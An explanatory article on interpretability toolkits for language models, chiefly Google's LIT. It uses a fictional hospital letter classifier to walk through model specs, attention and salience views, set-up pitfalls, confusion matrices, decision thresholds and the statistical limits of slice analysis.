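# Modular interpretability toolkits for language models: combining LIME, attention views, embedding projections and confusion matrices

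## What an interpretability toolkit is and what it offers

An interpretability toolkit is software that combines several methods for examining a machine-learning model in one interface or programming library. For a language model, the methods usually include tables of scores and errors, maps of the model's internal representations, displays of attention, and explainers that alter the input and record how the output changes. Each panel or output is called a view. The best documented toolkit is the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which Google Research released as open-source software in 2020 and later renamed the Learning Interpretability Tool.

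People need interpretability toolkits because a trained language model consists of millions or billions of numbers rather than readable rules. Anyone who wants to know why it made a mistake has to infer the reason from measurements.

In a fictional example, a hospital department has trained a small language model to sort incoming clinic letters into urgent and routine. It tests the model on 2,000 letters that clinicians have labelled, 200 of them urgent. An engineer looks after the model. A consultant physician, who can recognise an urgent letter but has never trained a model, wants to know why the model classifies some urgent letters as routine.

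### How a transformer turns a letter into a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model holds a table with one row of numbers, called an embedding, for every entry in that vocabulary, and each token starts out as its row. At this stage "discharge" has the same embedding whether a medical letter is about a patient going home or fluid from a wound.

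The layers sort that out. A transformer passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every token's list of numbers in the light of the other tokens. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, divide the main work of a layer into an attention block and a feedforward block. The attention block consists of several attention heads, and each head computes how much every token should draw on each of the others. Leaving out the labels for layer and head, the result for the token at position i is

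Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W

where xⱼ is the current list of numbers for token j, W is a matrix that the head acquired in training, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, the share that token j gets. The weights for one token are positive and sum to one. In a model that writes text, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In BERT, an older design that is common in classifiers, it can draw on the whole text. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a full attention display for one letter consists of 144 separate grids.

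The feedforward block then processes each token's numbers separately. Both blocks add their results to what was there before, so the final list for a token is its starting embedding plus everything the heads and feedforward blocks contributed along the way. Ferrando and colleagues show that this sum lets researchers measure how much a single component, such as one head, contributes directly to an output's score.

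The step after the last layer depends on the model's task. A text generator multiplies the last token's final numbers by one more matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. A classifier has one score per class instead. If the clinic model gives a letter 1.2 for urgent and 0.4 for routine, softmax yields probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, and the letter goes to the urgent pile.

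An attribution is a score for how much an input token contributed to the model's output. The simplest way to calculate it is to delete the token and run the model again. If deleting "breathlessness" lowers the probability of urgent from 0.69 to 0.41, the word's attribution is 0.28. LIME uses a related but more elaborate method. It makes many perturbed copies of the letter and fits a simple linear model to the results. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each embedding.

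A slice is a subset of examples that share some property, such as all letters from one clinic. The toolkit computes metrics for that subset alone. A counterfactual is an edited copy of an example, such as a letter with "denies chest pain" changed to "reports chest pain". The user runs it through the model to see whether the prediction changes.

### The problem the toolkits answered

By 2020 researchers had published many methods of this kind, but anyone who wanted to use several had to assemble them on their own. In *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, a post introducing the software, Wexler and Tenney (2020) observed that each technique often needed its own package or custom-built tool. In the accompanying research paper, *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) estimated that switching tools or adapting a new method from research code takes days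 of work. They gave no measurements to support this estimate, but it will probably seem plausible to anyone who has tried to get a published paper's code running again.

Earlier tools were each narrower in scope than LIT. TensorFlow Model Analysis computed metrics over large datasets but could not explain a single prediction. AllenNLP Interpret (2019) offered a modular set of methods for explaining one example at a time, but it was tightly bound to a particular framework for building models. Google's What-If Tool let users probe classification and regression models interactively by changing the inputs, but it had no access to the model's internals and was not designed for the particular demands of text. Tenney and colleagues considered the nearest predecessor to be Errudite (2019), an error analysis interface with a small language for transforming texts and testing the effect across a whole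 collection. LIT's developers wanted a similar integration for a wider range of models and tasks, and a design that let other people add views.

### Browser interfaces and programming libraries

LIT is a browser interface. A server runs the model, and the user works in a web page by clicking, typing and dragging. The other common form is a library of functions that the user calls from Python. Captum is a general-purpose library for PyTorch models. SHAP computes attributions using a method from game theory. Inseq handles models that generate sequences, and students use it in the Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course unit on attribution. ferret and Interpreto are made for transformer models of text.

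Using a library requires writing code, although a dozen lines may be enough. With that code, the engineer at the hospital can compute attributions for all 2,000 letters overnight and feed the results into other programs. Captum also gives deeper access to the model's internals than LIT does. Tenney and colleagues concede that their tool, LIT, needs extra code for methods that manipulate parts of the model directly, because it isn't tied to any one framework.

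The physician can use LIT without programming once someone else has set it up. Google hosts demonstrations with ready-made models that anyone can open. For the hospital's own model, the engineer must write a short Python script that loads the letters, wraps the model, declares the model's input and output types, and starts the server. He can then send the physician a link. According to the *UI Guide* from People + AI Research (PAIR), the Google team that develops LIT, the web address stores much of the session's state, so she can open the page with the same letters already selected. Later versions also let users load models and datasets from the interface, but this requires Python classes that a programmer has already written.

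The two forms overlap. An engineer can call LIT's LIME component from a script, without a browser, and get back a list of tokens with their scores. LIT also uses libraries such as SHAP, which the package record for its latest release, Google's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (2024), lists as required software.

### What LIT puts on the screen

Tenney and colleagues built the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) around three questions: why did the model make this prediction, when does it perform poorly, and what happens under a controlled change in the input? LIT's first version had ten built-in views, which they call modules.

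| View | What it shows or does | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Data Table | The examples in rows, with sorting, searching and filtering | Whole dataset |
| Embeddings | Each example as a point in a three-dimensional map, for a chosen layer | Whole dataset |
| Scalar Plot | Examples spread out by an output score, a metric or another number | Whole dataset |
| Metrics Table | Accuracy and similar scores | Dataset, selection or slices |
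| Confusion Matrix | Counts of examples by true and predicted label, or by the labels of two models | Dataset or selection |
| Counterfactual Generator | Edited copies of examples, made automatically | Selected examples |
| Datapoint Editor | The fields of one example, open to editing | One example |
| Predictions | Class probabilities, generated text or other output | One example |
| Salience Maps | Attributions as coloured backgrounds behind the tokens | One example |
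| Attention | Attention weights for each layer and head | One example |

The paper also describes six "user journeys", which are tasks someone might use the tool for. For the clinic letters, these would be as follows.

1. Explore the dataset: browse the letters in the table, or look for clusters of them in the embedding map.
2. Find interesting examples: pick out the urgent letters that the model called routine.
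3. Explain local behaviour: open one of those letters and compare the attributions that different methods give for it.
4. Generate new examples: reword the letter by hand, or have a generator swap words or paraphrase the text by translating it into another language and back.
5. Compare side by side: set the letter against its reworded copy, or last year's model against this year's.
6. Compute metrics: check whether accuracy differs between clinics.

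In practice the journeys overlap, as a demonstration by Tenney and colleagues shows. They tested how well a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative handled negation. They searched the Data Table for "not" and found 56 sentences, all of which the model had classified correctly according to the Metrics Table. They then opened one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie," in which the salience maps highlighted "not" and "ultimate" as important. To check this, they edited the review. Removing "not" made the model's prediction strongly positive, while replacing "ultimate" with "worst" in the original sentence made it mildly positive.

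Both edits changed the prediction as a reader would expect, and getting from an overall score to a direct test took only a few clicks. But this is weak evidence about negation. Even if those sentences were a random sample, 56 correct answers out of 56 would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 5%, and both edits were to a single sentence that the developers chose.

### How the views are linked

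LIT keeps one shared record of which model, dataset and examples are active. The views on the page work independently of one another, but they all use that record, so the user does not have to find the same example again in each view.

PAIR distinguishes the current selection, which can hold any number of examples, from the primary selection, the one example in that set that the single-example views display. Views such as the Metrics Table compute their results for the whole current selection. Suppose the physician clicks the confusion matrix cell for urgent letters predicted to be routine, and it contains 40 letters. Those 40 become the current selection. The Data Table highlights them, the Metrics Table adds their scores next to those for the full 2,000, and the first of the 40 appears in the Datapoint Editor with its attributions. She can step through the rest with arrow buttons. Slow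 methods need not update automatically. LIME has to run the model many times for each letter, so a user can switch off its automatic run and start it only when needed.

She can start from any view that shows many examples, selecting a group by drawing a loop around a cluster in the embedding map, clicking in the confusion matrix, or choosing rows in the Data Table. If she may want to return to a group, she can save it as a named slice and see its scores beside those of other slices in the Metrics Table. She can also pin one letter and compare it with each letter she opens afterwards.

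LIT adds counterfactuals to the dataset as new examples and never overwrites the originals. It records the source of each edited copy, so a user can view a letter with all its variants. PAIR warns that an edit can make the old label wrong, as when a generator replaces "good" with "terrible" in a favourable film review. If the physician changes "denies chest pain" to "reports chest pain" in a routine letter, the correct label may now be urgent. In that case, unless she corrects the label before adding the copy, the metrics will count a correct prediction as an error.

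The views mainly share a selection of examples. When the salience map shows a high attribution for "breathlessness", the physician still has to know that the attention view is worth opening and choose which layer or head to inspect there.

### From 2020 to the latest release

The paper came out in August 2020. According to announcements on PAIR's *lit-annoucements* mailing list, version 0.2 followed in November with a website and hosted demonstrations, and version 0.3, in April 2021, let users run the tool inside programming notebooks. In November 2021, Wexler (2021), in *[LIT Release v0.4] New features and new data modalities in LIT* announced LIT's support for images and tables, along with a method that tests how much a broad concept such as colour or gender influences a model.

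Wang (2022), in *[LIT v0.5 Release] Learning Interpretability Tool*, explained that LIT changed "Language" in its name to "Learning" because it handled a wider range of data. The same release improved performance on datasets of up to 100,000 examples; the 2020 interface could handle about 10,000 at once. Version 1.0, released in September 2023, added new page layouts and the option to load models from the interface.

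Later work turned to models that write text. Version 1.1 introduced attributions for generated text, which show how much the preceding tokens influenced a chosen part of the output. PAIR's *Releases* notes for version 1.1.1 list GPT-2, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral as supported models. Version 1.3, released in October 2024, made the tool easier to deploy on Google's cloud service, according to the copy of the release notes on SourceForge (2024).

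In 2026 the latest version on the official package page, Google's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, was still 1.3.1, released on 20 December 2024. The page described LIT as a research project under active development by a small team. The developers work on a separate branch of the code that is ahead of the published releases, so anyone who installs the package gets software from the end of 2024. A team with a newer generative model may therefore have to write its own wrapper. The package also requires a version of NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, below 2.0, so it cannot share an installation with software that needs a later one. The hospital's engineer is less likely to need a wrapper, because his model is a small text classifier, like the BERT-based model in LIT's quick-start example.

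## Connecting a model and a dataset to the toolkit

Before the physician can open any view, the engineer has to give LIT a short description of the clinic model and its letters. This description, called a specification or spec, lists each piece of data by name and type. LIT's views rely on it because they contain no code written for this model.

LIT is modular because Tenney and colleagues wanted parts that are self-contained, portable and simple to implement. Its code for LIME, for example, does not refer to any particular model. It checks for a text field and a field of class probabilities, and runs on any classifier that has both.

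### The parts of the system

LIT consists of a server written in Python, the backend, and a web page written in TypeScript, the front end. The backend hosts five kinds of part:

- A dataset is a list of examples with a spec for their fields.
- A model is a function that takes examples and returns predictions, with one spec for its inputs and another for its outputs.
- An interpreter takes a model and some examples and returns an analysis, such as a set of attributions.
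- A generator is an interpreter that returns new examples, such as edited letters.
- A metric is an interpreter that returns overall scores for a list of examples, such as accuracy.

Most of these parts need only one or two functions besides the spec. Suppose the hospital wants a score that counts a missed urgent letter ten times as heavily as a false alarm. The engineer can write a small Python class with one function that identifies the type of output the score applies to and another that computes the score. A new browser view takes more work, because he has to write it in TypeScript and rebuild the front end. PAIR offers only "best effort" support for such additions, according to its *Frontend Developer Guide*.

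The server also caches the model's predictions. When the physician clicks a cell in the confusion matrix, the other views can reuse the stored results for the letters in that cell. LIME benefits less from the cache because every perturbed copy of a letter is a new input.

### The specification, step by step

The server and the web page exchange data as JSON, a text format in which a whole letter and the label "urgent" are both just strings. PAIR's *LIT Python API* explains that LIT therefore uses a type system to specify how each part should treat a value. For the clinic model, the engineer could write the following specs, shown here without the surrounding Python.

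```
Dataset
  letter:  TextSegment()
  label:   CategoryLabel(vocab=["routine", "urgent"])
  clinic:  CategoryLabel()

Model input
  letter:  TextSegment()

Model output
  probas:  MulticlassPreds(vocab=["routine", "urgent"], parent="label")
```

The dataset spec describes the letter as ordinary text, the label as a category with two permitted values, and the clinic as a category with no fixed list of values. The clinic field is not an input to the model, but the physician can still use it to group the results.

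LIT first checks that the dataset has every field the model requires. Here the model requires only "letter", which the dataset has, so the check passes. If the engineer had called the model's input "text", the check would have failed, and he could have fixed the mismatch by renaming the dataset's field with one line of code.

LIT then runs the model, which returns the numbers 0.31 and 0.69 for one letter. LIT labels these numbers by matching them, in order, to the names in the "vocab" list, so the model gave routine 0.31 and urgent 0.69.

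The "parent" entry names the dataset field that holds the right answer. The metrics part finds the field of type MulticlassPreds in the model's output, takes the most probable class, and compares it with the right answer. In this example, it compares "urgent" with the clinicians' label. If the model also predicted which specialty should see the patient, the engineer would add a second probability field with its own parent, and LIT would score the two predictions separately. He can also mark "routine" as the negative class, which lets LIT compute precision and recall for urgent letters.

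Finally, the front end selects which views to display. Each view has a small function that checks whether the specs contain enough for the view to run. If they don't, LIT leaves the view out. Views can therefore appear, disappear or move when a user switches models or datasets.

### What the model exposes and what the user can see

The engineer could stop here. PAIR calls a model with this spec a black box, because it provides predictions but no access to its internals. To get more views, he has to add fields to the output spec and write code that fills them. PAIR's *Components and Features* lists what each method requires.

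| What the model returns | What the user can then see |
|---|---|
| Generated text only | The text, its differences from a reference text, and scores for how closely the two match |
| Class probabilities | Predictions, classification metrics, the confusion matrix, plots of scores, LIME, and edits that try to change the prediction by deleting words |
| One embedding per letter | The embedding map |
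| Tokens and their gradients | Salience maps based on the size of the gradients |
| Tokens, their embeddings and gradients | Salience maps that also show whether a token raised or lowered the score |
| Tokens and attention weights for each layer | The attention view |

The last four rows add to the views that class probabilities provide. The Data Table, the Datapoint Editor and simple word replacement need no special output from the model.

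LIME and the confusion matrix therefore remain available when the hospital has no access to the model's internals. Suppose the hospital rents its classifier from a company that accepts letters over the internet and returns two probabilities for each. The engineer can write a wrapper that sends the letters and receives the probabilities. The physician loses the embedding map, the attention view and the gradient-based attributions, but she can still find the misclassified urgent letters, run LIME on them and test edited copies.

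If the company returned only the word "urgent" or "routine", the engineer could convert it to probabilities of 1 and 0. This would not affect the confusion matrix. LIME would still run, but it would detect the effect of a perturbation only when the label changed, so it would miss a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.60. If the company supplied only a file of past predictions, LIT could display them but could not run LIME or test a counterfactual, because both require predictions on new inputs.

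Giving the toolkit access to a model's internals takes work and memory. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients over a series of inputs between a neutral baseline and the real one, requires the model to return its token embeddings and accept altered ones in their place. For a letter of 512 tokens, base BERT produces 144 attention grids of 512 by 512 weights each, or about 38 million numbers. The engineer may prefer to return attention from only a few layers, but the physician will then see only those.

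LIT decides which views to show by comparing data types, so a view can appear even if it doesn't help answer the user's question. If the engineer returns attention from every layer, the physician gets all 144 attention grids, whether or not attention has anything to do with the missed letters. If he leaves out the gradients, the views that need them are missing, and she may not realise they were an option.

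The engineer can supply some of that guidance himself. PAIR lets him choose which views a page contains, arrange them in tabs, and add his own text to a documentation panel or the welcome screen. He could give the physician a page with the Data Table, confusion matrix, LIME and a note on where to begin, but he would need to know in advance which views suit her question.

### The limits LIT's developers state

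In 2020, Tenney and colleagues named three limitations of LIT. It was limited to 10,000 examples, it required extra code for methods that manipulate the model, and it could not monitor a model during training. According to the current documentation, LIT can now handle more examples, but the other two limitations largely remain.

PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* now lists 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a comfortable dataset size for LIT, depending on the speed of the server and the user's computer. LIT still needs predictions for the whole dataset when the page opens, so PAIR recommends computing them before starting the server if the dataset or model is large. The embedding map and scalar plots may also be slow on older computers when they show more than a few thousand points. The hospital should not have these problems, since it has 2,000 letters and a small model.

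Many users no longer have to write this extra code themselves, because LIT includes wrappers for models built with Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used library of language models. These wrappers support many methods, including integrated gradients. An engineer with a custom model must still write code that computes the gradients and passes them to LIT.

PAIR still describes LIT as primarily an evaluation tool, with no official functions for training. The engineer can add a training function to his model class, as several of LIT's demonstrations do, but this won't let him watch training live. He could save copies of the model at several stages and load them side by side to see how it changed.

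Privacy may matter more to a hospital than any of these limits. The default LIT server has no access controls, so anyone with its web address can read the loaded data and query the model. The engineer has to put the server behind the hospital's login before loading patients' letters. He should also leave out the generator that paraphrases by translation, because it would send the letters to Google's cloud translation service.

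### Libraries tied to one framework

LIT works with almost any model because it uses only what the wrapper returns. But if a researcher wants to change something inside the model, such as switching off one attention head to see whether the prediction changes, an engineer has to add that ability to the wrapper. TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying transformers, already supports such changes through hooks, which are functions that run at chosen points while the model processes a text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that researchers can use hooks to store, modify, remove or replace the model's internal values.

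Libraries that give closer access to a model's internals support fewer models. According to *nnterp* (2025), a paper on a library of the same name, TransformerLens reimplements each model design from scratch. *MURANO* (2026) notes that this limits it to designs for which someone has added support. NNsight, another library, works on the original Hugging Face models, but the models' developers gave the same parts different names. The layers are at "model.transformer.h" in GPT-2 and at "model.model.layers" in LLaMA, so a script written for one fails on the other. The nnterp library adds a common set of names on top of NNsight and covers more than 50 model variants from 16 families.

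If the engineer needs only attributions, a library may be quicker. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for Hugging Face models with attribution methods for both classifiers and text generators, so it covers the engineer's BERT-style classifier. The library also has methods that explain predictions through learned concepts instead of single tokens.

These libraries can be modular too. CircuitKIT, a Python library built on TransformerLens, looks for circuits, which are groups of model components that together produce a behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes stages that exchange one typed record, which contains a score for each model component. A later stage can test or alter the components that an earlier stage identified, whereas LIT's views mainly share a selection of letters. But users run CircuitKIT through Python, the command line or configuration files,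 so the physician would need someone else to run it for her.

### How set-up goes wrong

LIT can check every example and model output against its declared type when the server starts, which should catch a missing field or a label outside the permitted list. Mistakes that don't violate the types will still pass, and the physician may then spend hours trying to explain an error the model didn't make.

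**Label order.** If the engineer lists "urgent, routine" in the model's vocab but the model returns routine first, LIT attaches each probability to the wrong name. With two classes, a true accuracy of 90% then shows up as 10%. Accuracy that far below chance strongly suggests swapped labels, since a model that had learned nothing would not be wrong so consistently. Words that raised the probability of "urgent" would also be shown as evidence for "routine" in the attributions.

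With three classes the mistake is harder to recognise. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). A user who posted the forum question *Why are some NLI models giving logits in opposite positions* measured an accuracy of 33% for such a model, then 99% after swapping the first and third labels. This is one person's report, and 99% is high enough that the model may have seen the test data in training. Guessing would also score about 33% on three equally common classes, so the user could have dismissed the model as useless. A confusion matrix would have distinguished a label swap from guessing, because guessing spreads errors across the table, whereas a swap leaves the neutral examples correct and exchanges nearly all the entailment and contradiction predictions.

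The engineer can't determine the model's label order from the dataset alone. Hugging Face's *Process text data* warns that some models do not follow their dataset's label order, and provides a function that renumbers the dataset's labels to match the model. In the discussion *id2label and label2id are incompatible with multi_nli dataset*, a user asked whether a model's label names needed correcting because they were in the opposite order to the dataset's. They did not, because the model had learned the labels in that order, and changing the names would have introduced an error. The engineer needs to find out which order was used in training, or test the model on a few letters whose urgency is obvious.

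**Truncated inputs.** Many models accept only a limited number of tokens. The settings of one small BERT-style model, for example, set the limit at 512 (lewtun on Hugging Face, *Align label mapping with mnli config of glue dataset*). If the wrapper cuts off the text beyond the limit, the Datapoint Editor still shows the whole letter. The physician may see a request for an urgent appointment in the last paragraph and wonder why it had no effect on the model's output.

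LIT treats tokens as part of the model's output, so a correctly written wrapper returns only the tokens that the model received. A salience map that stops before the end of the letter therefore suggests that the letter was cut off. The physician can also delete the last sentence and run the letter again. If the model never received that sentence, the probabilities will stay exactly the same. Comparing the accuracy in LIT with the score recorded after training may not reveal the problem, because the training code may have cut the letters at the same point.

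If the engineer loads a tokenizer with a different vocabulary from the one used in training, the model may look up "breathlessness" in an unrelated word's row of its embedding table. The model still returns valid probabilities, but its accuracy will probably fall close to guessing. A smaller mismatch, such as a tokenizer that handles capital letters differently, may lower accuracy by only a few percentage points. To check for a mismatch, the engineer can rerun the model on the same letters that produced the score recorded after training. The score should be the same. If it isn't, the engineer can run both tokenizers on a few letters and compare the row numbers.

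LIT can save its cache to disk so that the server starts faster. PAIR warns developers to delete these files after any change to the model. If a developer retrains the model and forgets to delete them, users may see the old model's predictions under the new model's name. If the new scores match the old ones to the last decimal place, the cache is worth checking.

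## Finding the errors with metrics, slices and confusion matrices

Once the engineer has checked the set-up, the physician can look for the letters that the model gets wrong. The engineer loads 1,000 of the 2,000 labelled letters, including 100 urgent ones, and sets the rest aside so that the physician can later check any pattern she finds on letters she hasn't seen. LIT's Metrics Table shows an accuracy of 93%, only three percentage points above what a model would reach if it labelled every letter "routine".

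### What the four cells show

The confusion matrix splits the 1,000 letters by their true label and the model's prediction.

| | Predicted urgent | Predicted routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled urgent | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Labelled routine | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

With urgent as the positive class, the 60 urgent letters the model caught are true positives (TP) and the 40 it missed are false negatives (FN). The 30 routine letters it flagged as urgent are false positives (FP), and the other 870 are true negatives (TN). The usual metrics are ratios of these counts.

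- Accuracy is the share of all letters that the model classified correctly: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 930 / 1,000 = 93%.
- Recall is the share of urgent letters that the model caught: TP / (TP + FN) = 60 / 100 = 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged letters that really were urgent: TP / (TP + FP) = 60 / 90 = 66.7%.
- F1 combines the last two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 63.2%.

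F1 leaves out the true negatives, so a large number of easy routine letters can't raise it. The model that always answers "routine" has a recall of zero.

Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally. Most hospitals would prefer a second model that missed only 10 urgent letters but flagged 60 routine ones, giving a recall of 90%, even though its accuracy would be the same 93%.

Real data can be just as lopsided. *Neo* (Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a confusion-matrix tool developed at Apple, examines a simple classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments. About 5,000 of the 47,872 test comments were mildly toxic, and the classifier caught only about 2,000 of them. A classifier that never flagged anything would still have been right about 90% of the time.

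Percentages can make a matrix easier to read than counts. Dividing each count by its row total shows that 60% of the urgent letters go to the urgent pile and 40% to the routine pile. Dividing each count by its column total shows that a third of the letters in the urgent pile are routine and 4.4% of those in the routine pile are urgent. The diagonal contains each class's recall in the first version and its precision in the second.

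The column percentages depend on how common urgent letters are. If only 5% of the hospital's real letters were urgent, the same model would have a precision of about 49%, although its recall would still be 60%.

### Moving the decision threshold

By default, LIT counts a letter as urgent when the model gives that class a probability above 0.5. A slider changes this threshold. Suppose that at 0.3 the model labels 80 urgent letters and 90 routine ones as urgent. Recall rises to 80%, precision falls to 47%, and accuracy falls to 89%, which is lower than the accuracy of labeling every letter routine.

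The hospital may still be better off. If a missed urgent letter does as much harm as ten false alarms, the total harm falls from 430 (40 × 10 + 30) to 290 (20 × 10 + 90). LIT can calculate the best threshold from the ratio of these harms. PAIR defines the ratio as the harm of a false positive divided by that of a false negative, so the physician should enter 0.1. If she entered 10, LIT would treat false alarms as the more serious error.

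LIT can also set a separate threshold for each clinic, for example to make recall equal across clinics. Any threshold that LIT fits to these 1,000 letters will probably do slightly worse on new ones, so the engineer should check it on the letters he set aside.

It helps to look at the probabilities before trying to explain the errors. If most of the 40 missed letters scored between 0.4 and 0.5, a lower threshold would catch them. If many scored 0.02, the model was confidently wrong about those letters, and the physician has more reason to read them.

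### Reading the missed letters

The matrix can't show why the model missed those 40 letters. They may all come from one clinic, or they may have nothing in common. In LIT, the physician can click the cell to open its letters in the other views, and she can also click the row and column headings. She can change the axes too, for instance to show clinic against predicted label.

The row heading is useful because it selects the whole urgent row, which lets her compare the missed letters with the caught ones. Suppose 20 of the 40 missed letters mention chest pain, and 30 of the 60 caught letters do too. The share is half in both groups, so chest pain does not distinguish the missed letters from the others. If only 6 of the caught letters mentioned it, the model's recall would be 23% for urgent letters with chest pain and 73% for those without, and the difference would be worth investigating.

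Some recent methods for analysing language models' errors compare failures with correct cases. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups similar failures and pairs those at the edge of a group with similar inputs that the model handled correctly. A language model then uses these pairs, along with typical failures from the group, to describe what went wrong. One method in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) prompts a language model to describe how the wrong cases it is given differ from the right ones.

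While reading, the physician will probably disagree with some of the labels. Suppose she decides that 10 of the 40 missed letters are really routine. The model classified these letters correctly, but they were counted as errors because their labels were wrong. They make up 1% of the dataset but a quarter of this cell, and correcting their labels would raise recall from 60% to 67%.

However, if she rechecks only the model's errors, her corrections can only improve its score. She would miss any urgent letter that both the clinicians and the model had called routine. A fairer check is to relabel a random sample from all four cells without seeing the labels or predictions. Görtler and colleagues surveyed 20 machine-learning practitioners at Apple and found that some also used confusion matrices to compare the original labels with those from a quality check. If two clinicians have labelled the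 same letters, the physician can put one clinician's labels on each axis and read the letters on which they disagree.

### Comparing two models

The axes can also show the predictions of two models. Suppose the engineer retrains the model and its recall rises from 60% to 65%. The physician selects the 100 urgent letters and plots the old model's predictions against the new model's.

| | New model: urgent | New model: routine |
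|---|---|---|
| Old model: urgent | 50 | 10 |
| Old model: routine | 15 | 25 |

The new model catches 15 letters that the old one missed, but it misses 10 that the old one caught. The physician can click the cell for those 10 to judge whether the hospital can accept the new errors. The improvement is uncertain, because if the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 42% of the time.

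### Slices and the Winogender case

If the physician already suspects that a property matters, she can slice the data by it and compare the metrics. In LIT's Metrics Table, ticking "clinic" under "Facet by" gives a separate row of scores for each clinic. Ticking a second field gives a row for each combination of values.

Tenney and colleagues used slices to look for gender bias in a coreference model, which works out who a pronoun refers to. They tested it on Winogender, a dataset that Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues built for this purpose in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). Each sentence mentions a person by occupation, another participant, and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" is the paramedic. Its partner sentence ends "even though she was already dead", so "she" is the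 passenger.

The dataset covers 60 occupations, with two sentence templates for each. Every template has one version with a specific participant and one with "someone", and each version appears with a male, a female and a neutral pronoun, for a total of 720 sentences. Ten crowd workers judged each sentence, and the majority chose the intended answer in 718 cases. The pronoun's gender should therefore make no difference to the answer.

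Tenney and colleagues used the Scalar Plot to select occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers were women, then sliced the results by pronoun and by correct answer. When the correct answer was the occupation, the model resolved 83% of male pronouns correctly but only 37.5% of female ones.

The paper doesn't give the number of sentences behind these percentages. Because Winogender repeats each sentence with each pronoun, the two groups should be the same size. The smallest size that fits both percentages is 24 sentences per group, with 20 correct answers in one group and 9 in the other. At that size, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 64–93% and 21–57%. Sentences from the same template are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

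The result is also better evidence of cause than most slices provide. Letters from two clinics can differ in length, vocabulary and kind of patient, so a difference in recall could have many explanations. The matched Winogender sentences differ only in the pronoun, so the pronoun must cause the different answers.

The model may respond to the pronoun in this way because it has learned which occupations are mostly male, or because it tends to link "he" to any occupation. Rudinger and colleagues found some sign of the second tendency in an older neural system, which linked 87% of male pronouns and 80% of female pronouns to the occupation. Slicing the results for mostly female occupations would help separate the two explanations. If the model had learned which gender is typical of each occupation, the gap should reverse for these occupations.

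The model may also make more errors on some pronoun forms than on others. *WinoPron* (2024) criticises the Winogender analysis for treating grammatical forms of the same pronoun, such as "she" and "her", as equivalent. On WinoPron's revised sentences, models did worse on object forms and less common pronouns. *WinoPron* therefore measures bias separately from a general inability to do the task.

None of these slices shows which training examples or model component is responsible. Rudinger and colleagues found one possible source of bias in the three systems they tested. Women held 38.5% of US manager jobs but accounted for 5.18% of mentions of managers in a word list that the systems used. None of the systems predicted that any manager was female. The researchers warn that their test can reveal bias but can't prove that a model is free of it.

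### Slices that look bad by chance

Suppose one clinic sent 8 of the 100 urgent letters, and the model caught 3 of them. Its recall there is 37.5%, against 62% for the other clinics. Before the physician calls the clinic, the engineer should work out how uncertain that figure is. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

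where p is the observed proportion, n is the number of letters, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.375 and n = 8, the interval runs from 14% to 69%, so the model may be just as good on this clinic's letters as on the rest. With ten times as many letters and the same recall, the interval would run from 28% to 48%.

A mild weakness in a large slice can therefore be better established than a severe one in a small slice. In a census data example from *FreaAI* (2021), accuracy was 68.8% on a slice of 122 people and 79.7% on a slice of 8,538, but the evidence of underperformance was much stronger for the larger slice.

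The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of slices. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that eight tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 34% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁸). For 20 clinics the chance is 64%. If the physician also slices by month and length of letter, she will almost certainly find a combination that looks alarming.

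Their tool, Slice Finder, searches combinations of properties automatically and uses two tests to filter the results. One is a significance test of whether the model's average loss, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the correct labels, is higher in the slice than in the rest of the data. The other checks whether the difference is large enough to matter, using the effect size

φ = √2 × (ψ(S) − ψ(S′)) / √(σ²ₛ + σ²ₛ′)

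where ψ(S) and ψ(S′) are the average losses in the slice and in the rest of the data, and the σ² terms are the variances of those losses. An effect size of 0.2 is small by the usual convention and 0.8 is large. Slice Finder also adjusts for the number of tests. Among the slices that pass, it puts those with the fewest conditions first and then favours larger ones.

Even when a search is careful, the slices it finds still need to be confirmed. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports what another search tool, SliceLine, found in the errors of language models. One slice with two properties had an error rate of 88%, and adding a third property raised this to 95%. The paper treats such slices as candidates and warns that a high error rate for a combination doesn't show that each property in it contributes.

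The physician can test her candidate slice on the 1,000 letters the engineer set aside, provided she chooses the slice beforehand. If those include only another eight urgent letters from the small clinic, she will still have too few to draw a conclusion and will need to collect more.

### Matrices with too many classes

The clinic model has two classes. If it sent letters to 60 specialties, the matrix would have 3,600 cells. In a coloured matrix, the correct predictions on the diagonal can also be so numerous that the errors are hard to see. Görtler and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as the model improves.

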